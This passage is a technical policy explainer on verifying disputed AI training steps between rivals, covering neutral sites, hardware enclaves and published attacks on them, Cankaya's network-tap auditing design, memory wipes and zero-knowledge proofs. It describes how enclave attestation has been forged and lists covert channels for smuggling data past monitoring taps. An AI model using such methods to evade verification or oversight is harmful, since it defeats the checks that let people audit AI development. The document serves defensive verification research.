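In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as "medium" and estimated that it would take one to six years to develop. They also rated partial reruns "medium", with an estimate of one to five years. These are rough expert judgements, and the ranges are wide partly because the timing depends on a political choice. Governments that accept strict guards and isolated staff could have a site fairly soon, but those that insist on chips both sides can trust may have to wait for new ones.

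Harack and colleagues thought that construction of a neutral site could plausibly start immediately, but that the main security problems had no publicly known robust solutions. In their view, one of the most important uncertainties in checking AI agreements is whether such a site is possible at all. Baker and colleagues describe building small, jointly secured clusters as an open engineering problem.

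None of the four works describes an operating site, and no government or laboratory appears to have announced one by December 2026. In 2023, Shavit urged companies and governments to start building neutral clusters, partly because outside auditors could use them to examine models without taking the weights away. A first trial would not need any secrets, because engineers from two rival countries could rerun a training step of Open-1B, whose data and weights are already public. Each team would try to smuggle a file out or falsify the verdict.

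## Rerunning the step inside a secure hardware enclave

An enclave protects secrets inside the processor, much as a neutral site protects them with walls, guards and searches, so the rerun could take place in an ordinary data centre, even one the other side owns. Cloud companies already rent out machines with enclaves, and the protection slows training only moderately. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers got past the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors with devices that cost $1,000 or less, so the security of a rerun depends largely on who can open the computer's case.

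### How an enclave shows what it is running

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A processor with an enclave blocks this access and encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel's first version, SGX, protected single programs. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which can hold a complete training program.

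Outsiders can't look inside the enclave, so they rely on attestation to find out which program it holds. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and puts the hash in a report, together with details such as the firmware version. The processor signs the report with a key that only this chip should use, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer can certify the key because it knows either the key or the secret from which the chip derives it.

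The program in the enclave can also add a short value to the report, so it generates a pair of encryption keys and adds the hash of the public one. After checking the report, the trainer uses that public key to encrypt the key to its files, a step called key release. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt the file key.

### From an approved program to a signed verdict

A disputed training step would pass through the enclave as follows:

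1. The two sides agree on a program that checks the trainer's files against the published commitments, runs the step and compares the result with the recorded hash. Each side compiles the program from the same source code and notes the hash that the attestation report should contain.
2. The host starts the program in an enclave. The challenger sends a fresh random number, which the program includes in its report so that the host cannot present an old one.
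3. Both sides check the manufacturer's certificate, the program's hash, the firmware version and the random number. If the job needs several machines, they check a report from every one of them and from every GPU.
4. The trainer sends the encrypted checkpoint, batch and training code, then releases the key.
5. The program decrypts the files inside the enclave, runs the step and hashes the result.
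6. At a time fixed in advance, the program outputs "match" or "no match" and signs the verdict, together with the random number and the commitments it checked. The report from step 3 ties the signing key to the approved program, so the host cannot change the verdict unnoticed.

The attestation covers the approved program, but the trainer's secret training code enters as data that the challenger never reads. The code's hash proves only that the trainer committed to it earlier, so the code could still load a stored result instead of computing it. To prevent this, the approved program could refuse arbitrary code and accept only a private model description written with a fixed list of operators, like Verde's graph. Such a description cannot open files or start other programs.

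The host can also cut the enclave's power before the rerun finishes, so the agreement needs a rule for what happens if there is no verdict, as it does when the rerun takes place at a neutral site.

### Training on protected AI chips

Nvidia's recent AI chips extend this protection to the GPU, which signs its own attestation report and exchanges only encrypted data with the protected virtual machine. In the Blackwell generation, the GPUs in a server also encrypt the data they send each other.

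Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows computation by running the same jobs with and without it on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. Protection increased the time per BF16 training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%, for a model with 41 billion weights. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size, which uses only some of its weights for each token, slowed by 11%. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

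Asad and Grunseid recommend BF16 for protected training because the slowdown was larger, at 24%, in FP8, an 8-bit number format. A trainer whose original run used FP8 cannot follow that advice in a dispute, because the rerun has to match the original bit for bit.

The eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough to train a model with roughly 70 billion weights. The 405-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would need six such servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, which the protection hinders more because a protected GPU cannot send data directly to the network card. The data has to pass through the CPU, over an encrypted link that carried only 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second per GPU in their tests.

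A slow network would probably matter less for a rerun than for the original training. If each of the six servers holds a consecutive block of the model's layers, neighbouring servers have to exchange about a terabyte of activations and gradients for a batch of 16 million tokens. Eight GPUs could move that much data in 13 to 37 seconds at those speeds. If the GPUs calculated as fast as they did on the smaller model, the step itself would take about 25 minutes with protection and 22 without. Meta's full cluster needed only 6 seconds per step, so delays of this length would have slowed it severely. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin NVL72 system to extend the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, which together have enough memory to hold the whole model, so the rerun would not need a network between servers.

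Protection can also change the result. Nvidia's protected mode blocks a feature that lets the switch between GPUs send the same data to several GPUs at once, so software that relies on this feature has to use another routine. It also disables the fine-grained timers that some software uses to choose the fastest routine for each calculation. Either change can alter the order of additions and make an honest trainer fail the check. The trainer should therefore choose routines that work in protected mode before the original run, and record them.

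Outsiders can examine only part of this system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, says that Nvidia's proprietary components make security analysis difficult. The study calls Nvidia's design a major step forward but finds that it does not always protect metadata. For example, the CPU encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU but not the details of the queue that holds them.

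### What the chip has to guarantee

An enclave guarantees confidentiality, meaning that the host cannot read the data, and integrity, meaning that the approved program ran on the right data and nobody altered the result. Which of these the parties need depends on where the machine is located.

| Host of the rerun | What the trainer needs from the chip | What the challenger needs from the chip |
|---|---|---|
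| Trainer | Nothing | Integrity |
| Challenger | Confidentiality and integrity | Nothing |
| Third party | Confidentiality and integrity | Integrity |

A trainer who hosts the rerun already knows all the secrets in it and can control every cable that leaves the building. Only the challenger has to rely on the chip in that case, because the trainer could fake a match. If the challenger hosts the rerun, it could steal the files or fake a mismatch, so the trainer has to rely on the chip both to keep the files secret and to report the correct result.

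In most current enclaves, integrity depends on confidentiality. On Intel processors, the keys that sign attestation reports pass through enclave memory. If the trainer can read that memory on its own machine, it can copy a key and sign a false report.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating integrity from confidentiality by using "exclaves". An exclave is not designed to hide data from its operator. Its signing key stays in a part of the hardware that no software can read, so reading all of the exclave's memory does not help anyone forge a report.

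Guo and colleagues developed exclaves for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant may suspect the others of skipping an agreed step, such as removing personal information. For every operation, the exclave signs a record containing the hashes of the input, code and output. An auditor can link these records into a chain covering the whole training run. Producing the records cut training speed by less than 12%.

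If a trainer had used exclaves from the start, a dispute over step 634,218 might not need a rerun, because the signed record for that step would show which code turned which input into which output. The hashes would still need salts. Exclaves require small changes that only a chip manufacturer can make, so Guo and colleagues built their prototype on existing AMD processors, with slightly weaker security.

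### What attackers obtained

Three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) built one for *WireTap*, and some of them later attacked newer machines in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham separately developed the third attack, Battering RAM. Several members of that team, with others, published *DDRop* in September 2026 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). XCA's *Mior* (2026), one of a series of attacks on AMD processors, needs no added device.

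| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the researchers obtained | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks fully trusted | Physical access; about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | On Intel, the power to read and write protected data; on AMD, hidden backdoors in protected virtual machines | Brief physical access; under $50 |
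| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On Intel, attestation keys from fully updated machines; on AMD, signing keys used inside a protected virtual machine | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On Intel TDX, forged attestation; on both makes, interference with protected virtual machines | Control of the server and a small, cheap board that takes minutes to install |
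| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | The power to read and change protected memory, or to forge attestation | Control of the server's software only |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that Intel and AMD server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore see when a value recurs, as with unsalted hashes, and this revealed enough to work out a signing key. Battering RAM and DDRop exploit the lack of a freshness check, without which the processor cannot distinguish current data from an old encrypted copy.

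According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have the repetition problem, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption as part of raising that limit to a terabyte. Earlier work had estimated that spying on memory traffic would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron.

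A stolen attestation key does more damage than a leak from one machine, because the thief can sign a report about any program on any computer. Chuang and colleagues also used one to defeat Nvidia's protection without attacking a GPU. A GPU signs its own report, but the CPU's enclave has to confirm that this GPU is the one it is using. With a forged CPU report, they could present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, and they ran AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. In a dispute, a challenger with a stolen key could trick the trainer into releasing its files to an unprotected machine, and a trainer with one could produce a signed "match" without running the step.

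The manufacturers say they never promised protection against physical interposer attacks. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Arm took the same view of Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025). After WireTap, Intel advised customers to keep servers in secure buildings and to use cloud providers with independent physical security (The Hacker News, 2025).

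That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the company has little reason to attack its own customer. But a trainer or challenger that hosts a rerun has a strong reason to attack, and unlimited time alone with the machine. Intel has also indicated that a firmware update cannot fix the encryption in existing processors, so a repair needs new hardware. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for that hardware.

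Some attacks, including Mior, don't need access to the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. A host can also recover text from an Intel TDX machine by watching which parts of memory a program uses while it splits the text into tokens. A trainer should therefore split data into tokens before sending it to someone else's machine.

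Exclaves would stop only some of these attacks. They would prevent the theft of a key from memory, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. They would not by themselves stop an interposer that feeds the processor old data, which could make the rerun use the wrong weights. And the attack on EPYC Milan reached the kind of protected hardware where an exclave would keep its key.

### Checking where the machine is

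If most of the attacks require someone to open the case, the parties can ask for proof that the machine is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation does not provide this proof. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker can divert an attestation-based connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

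The trainer could instead release its keys only to chips on an agreed list. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a way to build such a list. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The data centre's operator signs its own certificate for each machine's identifier. A user who finds the same identifier in the operator's certificate and in the report or manufacturer's certificate knows that the operator has registered the machine. The check takes about 5 milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

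TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation guards its machines and buys them from safe sources. It suits a rerun at a cloud company that both sides trust, but not one on the trainer's own premises, where the organisation signing the certificates is the party under suspicion. Physical security may also fail. KU Leuven warns that an attacker could reach a server through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that Battering RAM would leave no trace.

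### Where enclaves are good enough

The case for enclaves is stronger in disputes between companies. Two companies could rent machines from a cloud provider that competes with neither, have its staff seal and guard the servers, and list the approved chips. An attacker would then have to bribe or deceive someone inside the building and carry out a delicate hardware attack before the rerun ended. If the theft were discovered, the provider could lose its business and the victim could sue. When The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, there was no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

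Without an enclave, two companies would often rely on a human referee who holds a copy of everything, and METR's security incidents show the risk of doing so. With an enclave, the referee's staff would need no copy of the checkpoint, and a hacker who got into the referee's network would find only the verdict. Even an imperfect enclave is safer than giving a referee copies, provided that the laboratories keep their guards instead of relying on the chip alone.

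The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, have piloted an enclave for a related purpose. It ran an evaluation so that the evaluator did not need to see the model's weights and the developer did not need to see the test questions. The pilot used a public model and public questions in place of real secrets. It is evidence that a government body and an AI laboratory can agree on a program, check its attestation and release only the approved result. The pilot did not test whether the enclave would withstand a determined attacker, and running a finished model on test questions is much simpler than repeating a training step across dozens of GPUs.

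### Why rival states may trust no manufacturer

For states, the hardest problem is the manufacturer. It knows the attestation keys or the secrets behind them, so it could sign a report for a chip that does not exist, without physically tampering with hardware. A government that can give orders to the manufacturer could do the same. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a Chinese trainer that released its keys based on their certificates would be trusting the United States government not to do this. An American laboratory would be just as unwilling to rely on a Chinese processor.

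This suspicion already affects the chip trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, but it would find that hard to prove while their design is secret.

Baker and colleagues still think that security features in AI chips could eventually allow smaller margins of error than any other way of checking an agreement. They propose developing open designs that many experts can examine, building them into leading chips, and scanning finished chips to confirm that they match the design. Nobody yet knows how to make that comparison reliably, and states might have to replace the insecure chips they already own.

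### Two enclaves in one dispute

Rivals could also combine enclaves with bisection, so that no single chip decides the dispute. Two machines with processors from rival countries would rerun the same interval and record a salted hash after every step. If the final hashes agree, the parties compare them with the trainer's commitment. If the final hashes differ, bisection uses the two records to narrow the dispute to one operator, and a small computer that both sides have inspected can rerun that operator.

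If enclaves from two manufacturers each reran the step, the guarantee that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proved for two servers would apply to them, so one honest machine would be enough for a correct verdict. The two machines would have to produce identical bits on different hardware, which is possible but slow.

The same records would help a trainer whose run failed because of a faulty chip. Bisecting the trainer's record against an enclave's would locate the error, and a single wrong number in one operator looks very different from thousands of invented steps. If an enclave also served as the referee for that operator, a successful attack on that enclave would expose a few hundred megabytes instead of a whole checkpoint.

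Adding a machine from a second manufacturer strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, because a false "match" would need both machines to fail in the same way, whereas either machine could leak the secrets by itself. Rivals who trust no common manufacturer therefore have good reason to keep both machines in the trainer's building, where the trainer can block leaks without trusting the chips. The challenger then has to worry that the trainer will physically tamper with the machines.

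## Rerunning on the trainer's premises with equipment neither side fully trusts

If the machines that rerun a disputed step stay in the trainer's building, the trainer can guard every exit, but the challenger has to trust a result produced on its rival's premises. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design for this situation in which the secrets never leave the trainer's facility, even encrypted, and neither side has to trust a digital chip from the other. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published the design as a working draft so that engineers and policy experts could point out its mistakes. The draft concerns agreements between rival states and, like the neutral-site proposals, makes one "verifier" both challenger and referee.

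While the trainer's cluster runs, devices on its network cables record hashes of everything that enters or leaves. The challenger can later pick any of these hashes and demand a check. An auditing environment, a small sealed group of machines in the same building, then examines the data behind the chosen hashes and releases only an agreed result.

### Trusting glass instead of chips

Each side brings its own machine to the auditing environment. Both machines do the same work on the same data, and a result leaves only if they agree. A false "match" could get out only if the challenger's own machine failed, and a leak could be hidden in the verdict only if the trainer's own machine failed. If the two sides used separate enclaves instead, either enclave could leak the secrets. Here, the challenger's machine can send data out only through a cable that the trainer watches.

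The parts that both sides must trust contain no electronics that could run a hidden program. One such part is an optical splitter, which divides the light in a glass fibre so that two receivers get the same signal. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, and an inspector can check the join with a microscope.

A data diode lets signals travel in only one direction. In Cankaya's version, the sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. Splitters on both sides of the diode let the trainer check that no light is coming back.

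Cankaya relies on simple parts because of the history of nuclear arms control. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. They also established the idea of releasing only a verdict. A system called CIVET analysed a warhead's radiation readings and showed inspectors only whether it had passed.

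### Recording hashes for a later challenge

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. The challenger supplies taps for the cables between the cluster and the outside world. Each tap hashes the contents of each group of data packets and sends the challenger only the hashes. It cannot distinguish packets from a customer's question, a training file or an engineer's command. Its circuits do one fixed job, so it has no software for an attacker to take over.

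A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the trainer a copy of the hashes. The trainer recalculates them from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides note when each hash arrives instead of having the tap attach a timestamp, because the timestamp's last digits could carry a hidden message.

The trainer stores the traffic, or enough information to recreate it exactly, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which file or task. The challenger doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the auditing environment checks it against the data.

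Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that combines the tap with a filter. The filter stops a trainer from smuggling out the results of secret work inside ordinary traffic. Every packet has a header with some arbitrary values, such as a port number, and a computer can send one bit by choosing port 5001 instead of 5000. The device overwrites these values with random numbers. If one side chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side first commits to a number, then both reveal theirs, and the device combines them. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

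Nobody has yet measured how well the whole device works in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving customers would send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, about 8,000 times as much. Specialised chips hash far faster than a Python program, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Twelve hashing circuits with a combined speed of 410 gigabits a second would fill about 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. Other researchers have built a similar filter that handles 100 gigabits a second, but they did not design it for two sides that distrust each other.

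Storage is also affordable. A year of outgoing traffic from those 100,000 GPUs would fill 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This estimate is deliberately high because it assumes about 200 bytes of formatting for every token.

The same wrapping creates a privacy problem. If each packet contains one token and the device hashes each packet separately, the challenger can hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and use the matches to read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single fast hashing chip could guess any plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

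### What could still get past the taps

The filter leaves several ways for a trainer to send hidden messages out of its own cluster. Cankaya and colleagues estimated how much information most of these channels could carry.

| Where the message hides | Estimated capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of words | About 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 GPUs | Replay the answers exactly |
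| The number of packets released every 10 milliseconds | Up to 19 bits each time, or about 1.9 kilobits a second per cable | Fix the number of packets for each connection |
| The order of packets from different connections | Possibly very high | Fix the order |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | Look for suspicious failure rates |

The trainer could leak the most data through the choice of words in the answers. At 40 megabits a second, it could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes that the cluster works at full capacity, the trainer controls every answer, and replay tolerates small rounding differences. The leak rate would fall towards zero if the trainer had to reproduce every answer bit for bit.

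The device does not restrict hidden messages going into the cluster. It also can't stop signals that avoid the cable, such as radio waves or changes in power use. Cankaya would suppress these with radio jamming and filters on the power lines, and considers it realistic to reduce them to below a few kilobits a second, but not to zero.

### One challenged record in the auditing environment

Cankaya's example follows a customer's request, but the auditing environment could also rerun a training step. Suppose the challenger disputes step 634,218 of a run in which the trainer committed to its state after every step.

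1. The challenger sends the hash of the disputed record through a data diode, and a splitter shows the trainer what it sent.
2. The trainer supplies the checkpoint, batch, code and manifest entry. It adds the hardware and software details that fix the order of additions. Splitters pass the same data to at least three separate machines, one trusted by the trainer, one by the challenger and one by a third party.
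3. Each machine hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments.
4. Each machine has the step run again and compares the new state with the recorded one. It can also check the record against other agreed rules.
5. The machines compare their verdicts, and the environment releases a result only if they all agree.
6. The result passes through a cleaning stage and then goes to both sides.

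The cleaning stage is necessary because a laser in the challenger's machine could send more than the visible verdict, for example by slightly varying the colour of its light or delaying a pulse. To remove any such hidden signal, the trainer's equipment turns the light into electrical bits and sends them out again with its own laser, at times the trainer chooses.

However, the trainer could now alter the verdict, so another splitter sends a copy of the cleaned signal back to the challenger's machine for comparison. That machine would detect a change, but it also needs a safe way to report it outside the building, which Cankaya lists as an open problem. The secret codes for "match" and "no match" described for the neutral site would at least stop the trainer from swapping one verdict for the other.

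The trainer fails the challenge if it cannot produce the files or if they don't match their hashes. If the rerun gives a different result, the parties investigate, since the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the machines disagree with each other, no output is released and the parties investigate the disagreement. A rigged machine could cause such a disagreement to leak one bit of information, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to allow.

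The challenger's machine sits in the trainer's building for years, so tampering is an obvious danger. Cankaya proposes physically securing it with cameras, guards from varied backgrounds and random inspections, with tamper-evident seals only as an extra layer. Switching the machine off would not help the trainer, because a missing result also attracts attention. To fake a match, the trainer would have to make both the challenger's machine and the third party's machine produce the right output.

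### Giving the work to a fast chip that nobody trusts

A machine simple enough to inspect thoroughly is too slow to train a large model, and a modern GPU is too complex to inspect. Cankaya therefore divides each side's machine in two. The instructor, a small trusted device, stores the trainer's claim and makes the comparison. The executor, a fast but untrusted device such as an ordinary GPU server, does the calculations.

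The instructor gives the executor only the inputs, not the recorded result, so that the executor can't copy the result instead of calculating it. If the executor had the recorded result, a circuit hidden in the challenger's GPUs by the trainer's government could copy it and skip the calculation, and a false record would pass.

To rerun a training step, the executor would receive the checkpoint, batch and code, and return the new weights and optimizer state. The instructor would then hash these and compare the result with the trainer's commitment. The hashing circuits that Cankaya and colleagues describe could process the 4.9-terabyte state of the 405-billion-weight model in about a minute and a half, if the trainer's commitments used the same hash function.

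Cankaya argues that an executor that doesn't have the expected result can pass only by calculating correctly. This holds only if the inputs contain no hints. A trainer who secretly used different data could hide a copy of that data in an unused part of the code files, where a rigged GPU would be programmed to look for it. The instructor should therefore pass on only files in a strict format, with no room for extra material.

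The instructor can be very small. TrustGuard, an earlier research project, built a device that checks a processor's calculations before releasing the output. Its design took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it works as intended. TrustGuard relied on a single trusted checker, whereas Cankaya gives each side its own.

The executors need much more room. Cankaya thinks the whole auditing environment could fit into three server racks. With Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, that could be enough even for a training step of the 405-billion-weight model.

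### Proving that a machine's memory is empty

Taps at the edge of a cluster do not show what its chips do between messages. A trainer could keep a secret model in memory and continue training it whenever the chips were idle. Cankaya suggests occasional memory wipes, in which the trainer overwrites everything and proves that it did.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method that the engineering company has begun to test. The challenger sends a short starting value, which the machine uses to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones, so calculating any of them from scratch takes many steps. The challenger then asks for numbers from random positions and sets a deadline of about a millisecond. A machine can read a stored number in that time but cannot recalculate it. In Amodo's set-up, the processor can compute about 40,900 hashes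 in a millisecond, and recalculating a number takes at least 65,536. A machine that answers correctly must have filled its memory with the numbers, leaving no room for anything else.

Amodo estimates from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, one of the units in a newer Nvidia rack, would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. In one test, a one-terabyte drive wrote at its advertised 4,000 megabytes a second for only the first 12 gigabytes, then slowed so much that the whole wipe took over an hour and a half. Amodo corrected its first published figures after finding that they left out part of the security requirement, and the new figures are still estimates because it hasn't wiped a GB200 tray.

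Every device must be full at once, or the trainer could move hidden data from one to another during the wipe. Some memory always remains unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the wipe. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gigabyte, which is far too little for a large checkpoint but plenty for the training code and settings. So even if the trainer required the same proof from the challenger's machines after a dispute, it should still keep or destroy them.

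Wipes at these speeds would limit secret work but not prevent it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers wiping memory every few minutes, so that new checkpoints disappear before developers can finish uploading them to the servers that run the model. On Amodo's estimates, even a wipe that skipped the disks would take many times longer than the few minutes this requires.

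### Why training is harder to monitor than inference

Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference (running a finished model). A few hundred chips can hold the whole model and exchange data among themselves, so only text, commands and files cross the tap. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model would send out less than one gigabit a second, which a cheap network card can handle. Taps for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would cost about $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times as heavy as expected. That is roughly 0.01% of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

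Training produces far more traffic than inference, and most of it stays inside the building. In Meta's largest run, the groups of GPUs had to add up 207 terabytes of gradients every 6 seconds. That is about 35 terabytes a second, more than 800 times the outgoing traffic that Cankaya and colleagues expect from an inference cluster six times as large. Over a day, it would add up to about 3 million terabytes.

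Nobody could store all of that, so Cankaya suggests sampling the traffic between chips at random. The taps would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data centre, depending on how deep in the network they sit. Taps on the cables to the storage system, which carry training data and checkpoints, would cost another 0.3% to 0.5%.

Even then, the taps would miss a lot of traffic. Optical splitters work only on glass fibre, but many new systems connect the chips in a rack with copper. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and at least a year of preparation. Some groups of Google's AI chips contain more than 9,000 processors, so a leading training run could take place entirely inside one group, and its traffic would never cross a tap between groups.

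A dispute over a single step depends less on these taps. If the trainer committed to its state after every step, the auditing environment can rerun step 634,218 without a record of the traffic between chips. A match shows that the recorded step is correct. The taps would add evidence that the cluster did this work at the stated time and did nothing else.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, pointed out that the design fails if a government can build data centres that the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, called this a very important problem outside the draft's scope, and expected the solution to be more political than technical. This gap matters less in a dispute about a declared run, because the challenger already knows which run it wants to check.

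Another commenter argued that exact replay is too demanding. One unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break it, and the burden would push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step builds on the ones before and checking a sample supposedly always takes a lot of computation.

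A trainer that committed to the state before a step can have that step rerun alone, as Open-1B showed, so that last point goes too far. The slowdown is harder to judge. Open-1B trained far more slowly than it would have with standard software, but DeepSeek reports little overhead.

Some commenters worried about false alarms. Cankaya would let AI programs called inspector agents read the challenged records and judge whether the work broke the rules. If the agents often accused honest users, the challenger might learn to ignore their accusations, and a cheater could go unnoticed. Comparing two hashes requires no such judgement, but a faulty chip can still cause a false alarm by making the hashes differ. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on an investigation that reliably determines whether the cause was an error or cheating, but has not yet worked out how it would proceed.

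Cankaya was asked whether the design would rule out training across several data centres, and suggested treating each site as a separate island and sampling the links between them, so that the trainer never knows which link the challenger is watching. Cankaya also advised starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready, and linked to Amodo Design's June 2026 notes on methods for both. An audit of a finished model could reveal a forbidden ability, but not whether a given recorded training step was genuine.

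Cankaya acknowledges that comparing outputs protects nobody if all the machines share the same flaw, so they should come from different suppliers and have little code in common. This is feasible for the small instructors but much harder for the executors. If all three machines use the trainer's own type of GPU to get an exact match, a hidden circuit could make them all give the same wrong answer. To check for this, the challenger could recalculate a few randomly chosen operations on other hardware, as it could at a neutral site.

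Cankaya also relies on deterrence. A state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once, so the checks don't need to be perfect. Deterrence protects the challenger better than the trainer, because a trainer who cheats has to escape detection repeatedly, while a challenger needs to succeed only once to steal a training recipe. Cankaya accepts that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from the auditing environment could matter, and would guard it much more strictly than the rest of the data centre. But giving every monitored data centre its own environment would create many more places where a leak could happen.

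The draft leaves several practical questions open, including how to install and power each side's machines safely without creating another way for secrets to leak. Cankaya would replace the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. For a first hardware trial of the taps, Cankaya and colleagues suggest one server running a model, one gateway device and one server to check the results. They expect a small team of engineers could build the device in a few months.

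## Proving the disputed step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer keep its secrets off anyone else's machines. The trainer reruns the disputed step on its own computers, computes a proof that the recorded result is correct, and sends only the proof to the challenger. The challenger can check it in seconds and learns nothing else about the weights, data or code. The difficulty is producing the proof. Researchers can prove a fine-tuning step that changes a small part of a 13-billion-weight model, but they cannot yet prove a full training step of a leading model. The most detailed plan for such a model would prove only samples of its training.

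### What the proof shows

Suppose the dispute concerns step *t*. The challenger already has four commitments: *c*ₜ to the weights and optimizer state before the step, *c*ₜ₊₁ to the state after it, *d* to the training data and *a* to the training recipe. The trainer proves that it knows hidden values for which all of these statements are true:

- The starting state *S*ₜ matches *c*ₜ, and the recipe *A* matches *a*.
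- The batch *B*ₜ is the one that the recipe selects for step *t* from the data behind *d*.
- Running one step of *A* on *S*ₜ and *B*ₜ gives *S*ₜ₊₁.
- *S*ₜ₊₁ matches *c*ₜ₊₁.

An honest trainer can always produce such a proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The proof also meets the strict standard for leaks.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) separates public and hidden values in a similar way. Its proofs hide the training examples, gradients and optimizer state, and can also hide which examples the trainer selected. They reveal short digests of the data, the policy and the model before and after training, along with the agreed budgets and whether the run complied with the policy.

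None of this shows where the data came from, what else the cluster was doing, or whether the other steps were honest.

Most proof systems turn a computation into a long list of equations, called constraints, between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Correct values satisfy every equation, and random tests detect values that don't. These tests can take much less computation than repeating the calculation. To check a claimed matrix product *Z* = *XY*, for example, one can choose a random vector *r* and compare *X*(*Yr*) with *Zr*. For matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, this takes about 1.6 billion operations instead of 8.8 trillion, and a wrong product almost never passes. A proof system runs a similar test on committed matrices that the challenger cannot see. For functions such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

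The random-vector test needs exact arithmetic. GPUs round as they add, so the two sides of the comparison usually differ slightly even when the product is right. Most systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers and proving that version of the calculation. This is a serious weakness in a training dispute, because the trainer published a hash of the GPUs' rounded results, and the whole-number version produces different bits.

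### Hiding the architecture too

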